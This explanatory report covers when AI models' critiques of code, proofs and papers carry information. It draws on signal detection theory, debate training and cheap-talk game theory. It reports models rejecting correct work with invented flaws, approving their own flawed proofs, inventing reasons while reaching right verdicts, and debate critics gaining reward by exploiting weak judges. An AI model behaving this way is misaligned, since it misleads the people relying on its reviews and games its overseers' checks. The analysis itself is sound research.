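# When AI models' criticism of their own and each other's work is informative, and when it is cheap talk

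## When a criticism tells you something

People now ask AI language models to criticise work such as computer programs, mathematical proofs and scientific papers. Often the work was written by another model, and sometimes by the same one. People do this because models produce far more text and code than anyone has time to read, and a second model can read all of it. But a language model can write a fluent objection to anything, including work with nothing wrong with it.

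A criticism is informative if the critic (the model that comments) is more likely to make it when the work is flawed than when it is sound. If a critic reviews a program and writes "this has a serious flaw", how much the reader learns depends on the critic's hit rate, which is the share of flawed work that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work that it flags. If the two rates are equal, the reader learns nothing about whether the program is flawed, however specific the wording.

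Developers often publish only the hit rate, the share of known flaws that a reviewer finds. According to the LWN.net notice *The Sashiko patch-review system*, Roman Gushchin tested an AI reviewer called Sashiko on 1,000 known Linux kernel bugs. It found 53%, and human reviewers had missed all of them. That is useful to know, but a reviewer that objected to 53% of all patches at random would reach the same figure.

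### The same pile of answers, two critics

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Critic A flags 95% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, for a total of 285 + 630 = 915 flags. An answer it flags has a 31% chance (285/915) of being wrong, barely above the 30% chance for any answer. Critic B flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, for a total of 210 + 70 = 280 flags, and an answer it flags has a 75% chance of being wrong. A catches more errors than B, but its flags are almost uninformative because it also flags most of the right answers.

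Silence can also be informative. When B raises no objection, the chance of error falls to 12.5% (90 of 720). When A raises none, it falls to about 18%, so A's silence is more informative than its criticism, but A is silent on only 85 answers.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of error after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the critic's hit rate to its false-alarm rate. That ratio is 1.06 for A and 7 for B. If the odds of error start at 3 to 7, a flag from B raises them to 3 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the critic. If only 3% of the answers were wrong, the same flag from B would mean an 18% chance of error. B's flags would still be informative, even though most of them would be mistaken.

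### Three ways to be empty

A critic that objects to everything catches every fault, but its objections don't help you tell good work from bad. Some models come close to this. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, all since superseded, correct and faulty versions of the same short programs. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 98% of the faulty programs and 26% of the correct ones when asked for only a yes or no. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, it rejected all of the faulty programs and 73% of the correct ones. The longer prompt therefore made a rejection less informative. If 30% of programs were faulty, a rejected program would have a 61% chance of containing a bug under the short prompt and a 37% chance under the long one.

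Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of a failing input, and another 14% were claims that the program broke a requirement nobody had stated. Objections like these, to a flaw that does not exist or does not matter, are spurious critiques.

The opposite pattern is never objecting, which makes a model's approval useless for telling good work from bad. It turns up where a model grades its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go. The model tended to declare the proof correct even when a separately trained checker easily found flaws.

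In the remaining pattern, a critic reaches the right verdict but invents the reason. This is harder to catch because both rates can look excellent. For example, a critic may correctly reject a faulty program but say that it fails on empty lists when it fails on large numbers. The verdict is still informative, but a programmer who trusts the explanation repairs the wrong line. To detect this, someone has to grade the reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking proofs, compares the errors a model names with those that experts marked. An exact match scores 1, weaker matches score 0.75 or 0.5, and a wrong verdict scores 0. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted "right-reason hits" when five models audited restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Of the correct rejections, 98% named the requirement that the recommendation broke. The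 tasks were easy in one respect, because the models were always given the review that exposed the error.

### Inability and incentive

A critic can produce empty criticism because it cannot detect the flaw or because it has no incentive to report truthfully. More skill, more time or better tools can address the first problem, but the second requires a different reward, and extra skill may only make the critic's empty objections more convincing.

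Chen and colleagues take part of the separation from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise. The theory describes a critic by its sensitivity, d′, and its criterion, c. Sensitivity measures how well the critic distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion measures how much evidence the critic needs before it objects, and a negative value means it objects readily. The formulas are d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies. Critic A has a d′ of 0.4 and a c of −1.5, and critic B has a d′ of 1.8 and a c of 0.4.

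Their experiment kept the recommendations and the evidence fixed while making the account of how the recommending model had checked its work more elaborate. When the reviews carried no restaurant names, the hit rate stayed at 99% or above, d′ barely moved, and the average false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Qwen3-next-80b, the most extreme of the five, ended up rejecting 96% of the correct recommendations. With 30% of recommendations wrong, its rejection could raise the chance of error to 31% at best, so it is a real example of critic A. Across the whole experiment, its stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence didn't help identify the wrong rejections.

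A criterion can shift for reasons other than a bad incentive. Nobody in that study rewarded the models for rejecting, and labelling each review with its restaurant cut the 96% to 65%, so missing information explained part of the shift. A bad incentive can also look like a lack of ability. A critic rewarded for every objection would flag everything, and an outsider would compute zero sensitivity even if the model could tell good work from bad perfectly well.

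Finding out which cause is at work requires changing one thing at a time. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its code reviewer, reports two such changes. Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and the means to run it improved its ability, since it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Telling it to report as many problems as possible, rather than only the most serious, meant fewer missed bugs but more false alarms.

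### How a reward becomes a habit

In this report, saying that a language model has an incentive to object means that its training rewarded objecting. The model doesn't have to want anything. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several replies to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the better-scoring replies. This cycle repeats many times. If objections score better than agreement, the model comes to object more, and it keeps doing so after training ends.

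How much the criticism tells you then depends on what the grader measures. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early case, OpenAI's CriticGPT. The team sampled several critiques of each program and had contractors rate them. It then trained a second model to predict the ratings and used RL to train the critic to produce critiques with high predicted ratings. This rewarded critiques that contractors would probably like, which is close to rewarding the discovery of bugs but not the same. To close some of the gap, the team had contractors insert bugs into most of the programs beforehand, so raters could tell whether a critique had caught one. Longer critiques covered more real problems but also contained more invented ones.

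Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof checker with 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the checker's score for a proof and s is the experts' score, each on a scale from 0 to 1. This formula ignores the checker's reasons, so a checker that gave a flawed proof the right low score could invent the flaws and still get the full reward. The team had to add a second grader to check the reasons.

### A message and its reader

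Whether a criticism is informative is separate from whether it changes the outcome. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses two existing terms for this distinction: "positive signalling", when messages depend on what the sender knows, and "positive listening", when the receiver's actions depend on the messages. Both are absent in babbling, where messages do not depend on the truth and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is always possible with cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. But Farrell and Rabin (1996) stress in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still inform when the two sides' interests are close enough.

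In practice, how the reader uses a criticism matters a great deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped a weaker model judge answers only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. Some judges only summarised the criticism, as if it were testimony. Checking is easier when the critic attaches a certificate, such as an input on which a program fails.

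Even a reader who checks everything has to pay for the checking. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of raising a finding as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each C is a cost. Say that catching an error saves 5 units, and that a check and a false alarm cost 1 unit each. A flag from critic B is then worth 2.5 units, and a flag from critic A loses about 0.1. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, a figure that records use. It is only indirect evidence that the comments were true.

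### Who criticises whom

In self-critique, the model that produced the work (the proposer) is also the critic, so both causes of empty criticism can easily arise. The gap in knowledge that caused an error may also keep the model from noticing it, and a model whose training rewarded good-looking answers has an incentive to approve its own. It may also admit small faults because readers find that reassuring. Criticism is display when a model produces it for its effect on the reader, regardless of the state of the work.

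In debate, models argue against each other, and a judge (a person or a model) reads the exchange and decides whether the work is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the proposer solves a mathematics problem, the critic replies, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In one of the prompts, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward still rose with every vote it turned against a correct solution. The critic could therefore gain from judge hacking, which means winning approval through the judge's errors instead of by being right. Elasky and colleagues use a less adversarial format in which the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win.

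Consultancy is the comparison case for debate. One model argues for its answer, and the judge decides without hearing from a critic. If debate does no better than consultancy, the critic has added nothing the judge could use.

In peer discussion, several models exchange answers and comments, then vote or converge, with no judge and no winner. Researchers often call this "debate" too, which causes confusion because no model gains by exposing another's error.

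A review panel collects separate reviews of the same work and combines them by a rule. In their most compute-intensive runs, Shao and colleagues took 64 reviews of each proof and stopped searching once a proof passed all 64. The choice of rule affects both how many wrong answers the panel catches and how many right ones it rejects. Suppose three copies of critic B erred independently. Rejecting an answer after any single objection would catch 97% of the wrong answers but also reject 27% of the right ones. Requiring two objections would catch 78% of the wrong answers and reject 3% of the right ones, and 92% of the rejected answers would be wrong. But copies of one model do not err independently, so a real panel of them gains less.

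### Two scores for a judge

A judge's verdicts also have hit rates and false-alarm rates, which researchers often combine into a single number. Plain accuracy is a bad choice for that number because a judge that approves everything is right on 70% of the 1,000 answers.

Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 for this reason, since it scores the two verdicts separately. For the verdict "wrong", precision is the share of such verdicts that are true, and recall is the share of wrong answers that receive the verdict. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. F1 for the verdict "right" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two. A judge that repeated critic B's verdicts would have an F1 of 0.72 on wrong answers and 0.89 on right ones, and so a macro-F1 of 0.81.

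Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), partly because it registers a judge's drift towards approval and towards rejection alike. Write TP for wrong answers rejected, TN for right answers approved, FP for right answers rejected and FN for wrong answers approved. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It runs from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Zero means the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and by convention a judge that always gives the same verdict also scores zero.

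| Judge's rule | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 30% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Approve everything | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Repeat critic A | 36% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Repeat critic B | 84% | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Macro-F1 ranks critic A below a judge that approves everything, but its MCC is slightly positive because its verdicts carry a little information. An uninformative judge has no fixed macro-F1, so a value such as 0.41 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were wrong. Both scores count only verdicts, so a judge that invented all its reasons would score the same as one that gave real reasons for the same verdicts.

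## The theory of talk that costs nothing

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published what became the standard economic model of cheap talk, in which an expert advises a listener who must act, and the expert faces no direct penalty for anything it says. This framework fits a critic and its reader well. It assumes the critic sees every flaw perfectly, so any empty criticism must result from the critic's incentives. For a language model, the counterpart of those incentives is whatever its training rewarded.

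### Why a biased critic can only speak in broad grades

Let a flaw have a true severity θ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (fatal), with every value equally likely. The critic sees θ and sends a message. The reader sees only the message and picks a response a, also between 0 and 1, such as how much effort to put into repairs. Their payoffs are

$$u_{\text{reader}} = -(\theta - a)^2, \qquad u_{\text{critic}} = -(\theta + b - a)^2$$

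so the reader wants a response that matches the severity, and the critic wants one that is higher by b. Both of them know b, the critic's bias.

Exact reports aren't credible when the critic wants the reader to believe that the severity is higher than it is by some amount b. If the reader took reports at face value, a critic that saw a severity of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b. If the reader then subtracted b from every report, the critic would report 0.5 + 2b, and so on. But Farrell and Rabin point out that a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the reader recognises only a few broad grades, the smallest exaggeration available may be larger than the critic would like, in which case it would do better to report the true grade.

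Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of the model, the critic divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval the severity falls in. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

Take two grades, "minor" for severities below some cut t and "serious" for those above it. The reader's best response to each word is the average severity in that grade, which is t/2 for "minor" and (1 + t)/2 for "serious". The critic will respect the cut only if a flaw of severity exactly t leaves it indifferent between the two words. Its ideal response to that flaw, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

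$$t + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{t}{2} + \tfrac{1+t}{2}\right] \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

At b = 0.1 the cut falls at 0.3, and the reader responds with 0.15 to "minor" and 0.65 to "serious". A critic that sees a severity of 0.2 prefers a response of 0.3, so it says "minor", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. A critic that sees 0.35 prefers 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "serious".

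A third grade doesn't fit. The general condition for neighbouring cuts, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, derives it, is

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

which means that each grade must be 4b wider than the grade below it. With b = 0.1, three grades would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, and these add up to more than 1 even if w is zero. In general, N grades fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At b = 0.25 or more, even two grades fail and only babbling is left.

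| Bias b | Most grades possible | Cuts between them | Reader's remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The last column gives the reader's average squared error as a share of the error with no message. Even a small bias removes a lot of detail, mostly at the severe end of the scale. A critic with a bias of 0.1 can credibly call a flaw minor, but when it calls a flaw serious, the reader learns only that the severity is somewhere between 0.3 and fatal.

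The critic doesn't gain from exaggerating, because the reader knows its bias and, on average, fully corrects for it. The critic's expected payoff equals minus the reader's remaining error, minus b². So the critic, like the reader, would be better off with finer grades if the reader could believe them.

More rounds of conversation help only a little. Wolitzky works through Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's example, in which b is again 0.1. The critic first says whether the severity exceeds 0.2. If it does, a public lottery gives the critic a 5 in 9 chance to say whether it also exceeds 0.4. If the critic loses the lottery, the reader responds with 0.6 to any flaw above 0.2, and this risk deters the critic from passing off a mild flaw as a worse one. The reader's remaining error falls from 37% to 36%. At this bias, even a trusted go-between who added noise to the critic's messages could not lower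 it further.

The table gives upper limits, not predictions, because babbling is an equilibrium at every b. Game theorists have standard tests for discarding implausible equilibria, but those tests cannot choose between equilibria in cheap-talk games, according to *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025). Farrell and Rabin rely on common sense instead. Listeners who share the speaker's language start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If the speaker has no reason to lie, listeners don't treat the words as noise.

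### A critic that always wants "reject"

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the critic's preferred response is stronger when the flaw is worse, so its incentives depend partly on the truth. A critic rewarded for every rejection it wins has the same incentive to push for rejection however good the work is.

Suppose a critic wants the work rejected whatever its quality, and the reader rejects more often after hearing "flawed" than after hearing "sound". The critic will then say "flawed" every time, regardless of the state of the work. The word therefore gives the reader no reason to reject more often, which contradicts the assumption that the reader does so. The reader will instead decide as it would have without a critic.

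Adding a middle verdict such as "revise" doesn't make the critic's verdicts informative. If 30% of the work is wrong, the reader's estimates of the chance of error must average 30% over the messages it might receive. If one message raises the estimate to 60%, another must lower it below 30%. A critic that always prefers a harsher verdict will never send that reassuring message if the reader acts on it.

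Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, analyzed the general case in which the sender's preferences over the reader's actions don't depend on the truth. Every message the sender uses must then bring it the same payoff, because the sender would drop any message that brought less. The sender can gain from talking only if it can avoid sending any message that leaves it worse off than silence.

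This is possible when the reader's options differ in kind and not just in harshness. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be the good one. Honest advice would fail because the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

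But the think tank can keep some credibility by making its favourite recommendation less reliable. It recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is then 75% confident in it, which leaves them indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. If the lawmaker decides by tossing a coin, recommending reform 2 brings the think tank an average of 1, the same as recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to deviate. The lawmaker learns something, and the think tank gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by staying silent. Talk would not help the think tank if there were only one reform to recommend.

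Lipnowski and Ravid's 2017 draft of the same paper shows that even the yes-or-no critic's messages can carry information, as long as they don't affect the decision. Suppose again that 30% of the work is wrong and that the reader rejects only when the chance of error exceeds 50%. If the critic's messages moved that chance to 20% or 40%, the reader would accept either way, so the critic would have no reason to mislead. But it would have no reason to inform either, so the result is of little help to anyone who wants to use the critic.

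### Ranking flaws instead of asserting them

A critic that wants every flaw to look serious can't credibly call any one flaw serious, but it may still be able to say credibly which of two flaws is worse. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) explain that a comparison makes the reader think one flaw is more serious and the other less, so the critic's gain on one comes with a loss on the other.

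Suppose two flaws have independent severities, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a message, the reader estimates both at 1/2. If the critic names the worse one, the estimates become 2/3 for that flaw and 1/3 for the other. A critic whose payoff is the sum of the two estimates gets 1 whichever flaw it names, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

A critic with a favourite can also be informative, but not through a plain ranking. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a news network wants the public to take two political scandals seriously but cares four times as much about the first. If viewers believed a plain ranking, the network would always name the first scandal. Its message can still inform viewers if they discount the one they expect from it. With the severities above, the network does equally well with either message if playing up the first scandal moves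 the estimates to about 0.56 and 0.26, and playing up the second moves them to 0.44 and 0.74. (Four times the first number plus the second comes to 2.5 in both cases.) Viewers therefore raise their estimate of a scandal only slightly when the network plays up the one it favours, and much more when it plays up the other.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that some informative comparison exists for any continuous preferences of this kind, provided that the sender knows about at least two things and the reader knows the sender's slant. If the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of N estimates, it can reveal almost everything except for one dimension, the one along which a higher value always raises its payoff. For a critic whose payoff rises when any flaw looks worse, the hidden dimension is how bad the flaws are overall. The critic can therefore rank its objections honestly by severity without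 revealing whether the work deserves rejection, since even a nearly perfect program has a worst flaw.

These equilibria may be fragile. The sender tells the truth only because it is indifferent between its messages, so, as Wolitzky notes, a tiny preference for one outcome might determine what it says. Chakraborty and Harbaugh partly answer this worry by showing, for example, that a sender with the expected slant can still inform the reader if senders with other slants are rare enough.

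### What a second critic adds

The value of asking a second critic depends on whether it shares the first critic's bias. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two informed experts in turn. Consulting both is never worthwhile if they are biased in the same direction, but always is if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing biases, the decision maker may learn everything the experts know if they can also rebut each other.

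The experts in that model know the truth, so a second expert can help only by counteracting the first one's incentive to distort it. A panel of real critics trained on the same reward may still catch more flaws than a single critic, but by this argument it can't counteract an incentive to exaggerate that they all share.

In theory, a reader can get the whole truth from two critics by believing them when they agree and, when they disagree, taking an action that both dislike. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders". Neither critic gains by lying alone, but the scheme depends on critics never making honest mistakes. Marco Battaglini tested it by allowing a small chance that a critic has seen something random instead of the truth, so that a disagreement no longer proves that somebody lied. If only one quality of the work is in dispute and the critics' biases are large enough, no equilibrium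 in which the reader learns the whole truth survives this test. This result is relevant to language models because they often make honest mistakes.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when two or more qualities are in dispute, the reader can generally learn everything from two senders, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a program has a security flaw and a speed flaw. One critic wants only the security flaw to look worse, and the other wants only the speed flaw to look worse. The reader can ask each critic about the flaw in which it has no stake, so neither has a reason to lie.

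The same approach works for more complicated biases, because each critic can report on a combination of flaws that it has nothing to gain from distorting. A critic that wants to exaggerate both flaws by the same amount has no reason to distort the difference between them, so it can still credibly report which is worse. A second critic with the same bias could only repeat that difference, so Battaglini's result requires biases that don't lie along the same line.

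It also requires that critics be free to report any combination of severities. If the two severities can't add up to more than 1, for instance, a critic that wants the security flaw to look worse will understate the speed flaw so that it can report a higher severity for the security flaw. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed that limits like this can rule out full revelation when the critics might be mistaken. Partial information from several critics is the more realistic case, but Wolitzky found little work on it.

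### Criticism as a bid to look discerning

So far the critic has cared about what the reader does with the work, but it may care more about what the reader thinks of the critic. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen called this situation reputational cheap talk in a 2006 paper of that name. In their model, an expert wants to seem well informed, and the people judging the expert eventually learn the truth and compare it with the report. Even so, the expert typically does not want to report exactly what it saw, and in equilibrium it can credibly communicate only part of it.

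In a small example of how this can happen, half of all critics are skilled and judge a piece of work correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are right 50% of the time. No critic knows which kind it is. A reader who expects critics to report honestly will put the probability that a critic is skilled at 64% after a correct verdict and 17% after a wrong one.

Suppose that 20% of the work is flawed and a critic thinks it has found a flaw. Given how often critics err, the chance that the flaw is real is only 37%. If the critic says "flawed", it can expect the reader to end up 34% confident that it is skilled, compared with 47% if it says "sound". So it says "sound" and withholds evidence that would have nearly doubled the reader's estimate of the risk. The critic has no preference about the work, but it still suppresses bad news because reporting it would probably make the critic look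 unskilled.

If nobody ever finds out the truth, a critic's reputation depends on the criticism alone, and the pressure on the critic depends on how clever readers think harsh critics are. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested how readers judge such critics in two experiments, published in 1983 as *Brilliant but Cruel*. Participants read excerpts from real positive and negative book reviews, and rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive ones, but less likeable. This held even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful.

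Economic theory assumes fully rational readers, who would not keep mistaking harshness for intelligence. If harshness made critics seem intelligent, every critic would be harsh, and harshness would no longer indicate anything about the critic. The readers in Amabile's experiments still credited harsh reviewers with intelligence. Her experiments measured what readers think of harsh reviewers, so they can't show how often reviewers are harsh in order to impress. But they do show that readers reward harshness, which could matter wherever readers' ratings are used to train a critic, as contractors' ratings were for OpenAI's CriticGPT. If the raters can't check the objections, a harsh tone may score well whether or not the work has a flaw.

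### What these models assume about the sender

Apart from the reputational models, all of this theory assumes that the sender has perfect knowledge, so it leaves out a critic that doesn't know whether the work is flawed and objects anyway. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) studies readers who can't be sure that the sender is informed. The paper also notes that the standard model contains no liars in the ordinary sense. Lying requires words with an agreed meaning, and in cheap-talk models words get their meaning only from how the sender uses them.

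The theory also assumes that the reader knows the size and direction of the sender's bias, b. A reader who wrongly believed that b was zero would believe every exaggeration. This may be the least realistic assumption, because someone who uses a commercial model as a critic rarely knows what its training rewarded.

The theory also assumes that the sender tells the truth only when doing so serves its interests. Farrell and Rabin make this assumption but note that real people lie less than game theory suggests they should. Experiments with language models as senders can test whether they also lie less than the theory suggests. Even a slight reluctance to lie could greatly increase how much the reader learns. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models senders whose payoff falls when they depart from a private benchmark, such as an analyst's own valuation model. If departing doesn't lower the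 payoff at all, senders give only the broad grades of Crawford and Sobel. If it lowers the payoff slightly, the reader can learn almost everything, although the senders inflate their reports heavily.

Finally, the sender chooses each message afresh and can't commit to a rule in advance. If the think tank could commit to its mix of recommendations, the lawmaker could safely pass reform 2 whenever the think tank recommended it, and the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3. A language model whose weights no longer change is closer to this committed sender, because its training incentives have left it with a fixed tendency to object under some conditions and not others. A reader can measure that tendency on work with known flaws, and doesn't have to reason about motives as long as the new work resembles the test cases.

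## The theory of credible criticism: costs, evidence and admissions against interest

Cheap talk carries little information because the critic loses nothing by making a false objection and the reader can't check it. A critic can become more believable, without becoming less biased, if it would lose something by objecting falsely or if the reader can check what it says. It can also become more believable by saying something it had good reason to withhold.

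### A signal has to cost the liar more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) gives an example in which a job applicant is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who can't tell which but can see how much education the applicant has. A unit of education costs a weaker applicant 1 and a stronger applicant ½, and it makes neither more productive.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1. Weaker applicants, for whom reaching it costs y*, won't do so if y* is above 1. Stronger applicants, for whom it costs y*/2, will if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. Below that range everyone gets the education, and above it nobody does. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) finds the same two limits for reassuring messages between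 hostile groups. Bad actors copy a message that costs too little, and nobody sends one that costs too much.

If education cost both groups the same, no threshold would separate them, because any level worth getting for one group would be worth getting for the other. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each stronger applicant 0.4 more and gives the employer no more information.

Biologists have argued for decades about whether signals are honest because they are burdensome. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is believable evidence of quality because it is a handicap, and he later extended this "Handicap Principle" to all honest signals. It became widely accepted after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated it. But honesty in Grafen's model depends on the same increase in display harming weak males more than strong ones, which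 is Spence's condition. Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that the model therefore supports a different idea from Zahavi's, in which males invest efficiently in their displays and honesty doesn't require waste.

A signal can be honest even if it has no cost. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Magnus Enquist in which two animals contest a resource and each can signal "strong" or "weak" at no cost. A weak animal that bluffs will scare off other weak animals but will have to fight strong ones. If half of its rivals are strong, and it gains 1 from a successful bluff but loses 3 in a fight with a strong rival, it loses 1 on average by bluffing and does better to signal honestly. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a broad class of these games that the stability of honesty depends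 on how a cheat would fare, not on the cost to an honest signaller.

### When everyone can write at length

For a critic, the equivalent of education is anything visible that takes effort, such as a long review full of specific comments. Such a review used to be some evidence that the reviewer had studied the work, because it was harder to write without doing so.

The best data on how language models affect signals of this kind come from hiring. Workers on Freelancer.com bid for small programming jobs, and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures how closely they tailored each written application to the job. Before language models were common, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language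 models spread, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the correlation fell even for letters written without it, so careful human writers also lost a way to stand out. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. A reader of AI criticism could likewise rely on a critic's measured hit rate and false-alarm rate instead of how thorough its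 review looks.

A signal can remain informative even when it costs little. If education became a hundred times cheaper for both of Spence's groups, a threshold between 100 and 200 units would still separate them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a related result in a model where workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. As long as workers can't sell their output elsewhere, employers can still work out everyone's ability, and unless AI is very cheap, the ablest workers have to work harder than before to stay ahead of the bought work.

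Length does little to make a language model's criticism credible, because the model can write a long review about as easily when it has found no flaw as when it has. Requiring reviews a hundred times longer wouldn't help, because nobody would read them. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared human reviews of papers, which averaged 155 words, with reviews by 12 language models, whose averages ranged from 194 to 516 words. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) describes a template with 40 numbered weaknesses and 40 numbered questions, most of them peripheral requests such as "please report standard deviations". Many of these items would fit almost any paper, even though they look specific. Extra length also may not change much. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) cites a randomized trial at the machine-learning conference ICML in which allowing reviewers limited use of language models made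 reviews 5.5–7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged.

A false objection can still be harder or riskier to make than a true one if the critic has to include something that is easy to provide only when the flaw is real. A stake does this, because a critic that bets part of its reward on an objection expects to lose more when the objection is false. An input that makes the program fail is the extreme case, because a correct program has none.

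### Evidence and the meaning of silence

When readers can check evidence, its absence is informative too. Suppose a model has written a program and run it on a set of tests. It can show its score or withhold it but can't fake it, and it does whichever makes the reader think better of the program. The reader knows that the model has a score, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

If readers assumed that a hidden score was the average, 50, any model with a higher score would show it. The scores still hidden would then average 25, so models with scores above 25 would show theirs too. This process, which economists call unraveling, repeats until only a score of zero stays hidden, so readers are right to assume that a hidden score is zero.

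Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both developed the argument around 1980. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. A buyer who understands this strategy also won't overestimate on average. Since the buyer's estimate is never too low and isn't too high on average, it must be right every time.

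The proof works only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom points this out and suggests studying a seller whose amount of data the buyer can't verify. Ronald Dye analysed such a case in 1985, in which the informed party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose, in the test example, there is a 50% chance that the model never ran the tests. A model with a bad score can then pass for a model that has no score. It will hide any score below 41, and the reader's best estimate after silence is also 41. Even if the chance that it ran the tests is 90%, it can still hide any score below 24.

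The same logic applies in reverse to a critic with an incentive to get the work rejected. It will show a failing input whenever it has one, so a reader who knows this should give little weight to an objection that comes without one. The missing input is stronger evidence that the work is sound if the critic is good at finding faults. If 30% of programs are faulty and the critic finds a failing input for 80% of the faulty ones, its failure to show one lowers the chance of a fault to 8%. If it finds one for only 20% of them, the chance falls only to 26%. A sceptical reader can correct for the critic's incentives but has to measure its ability some other way.

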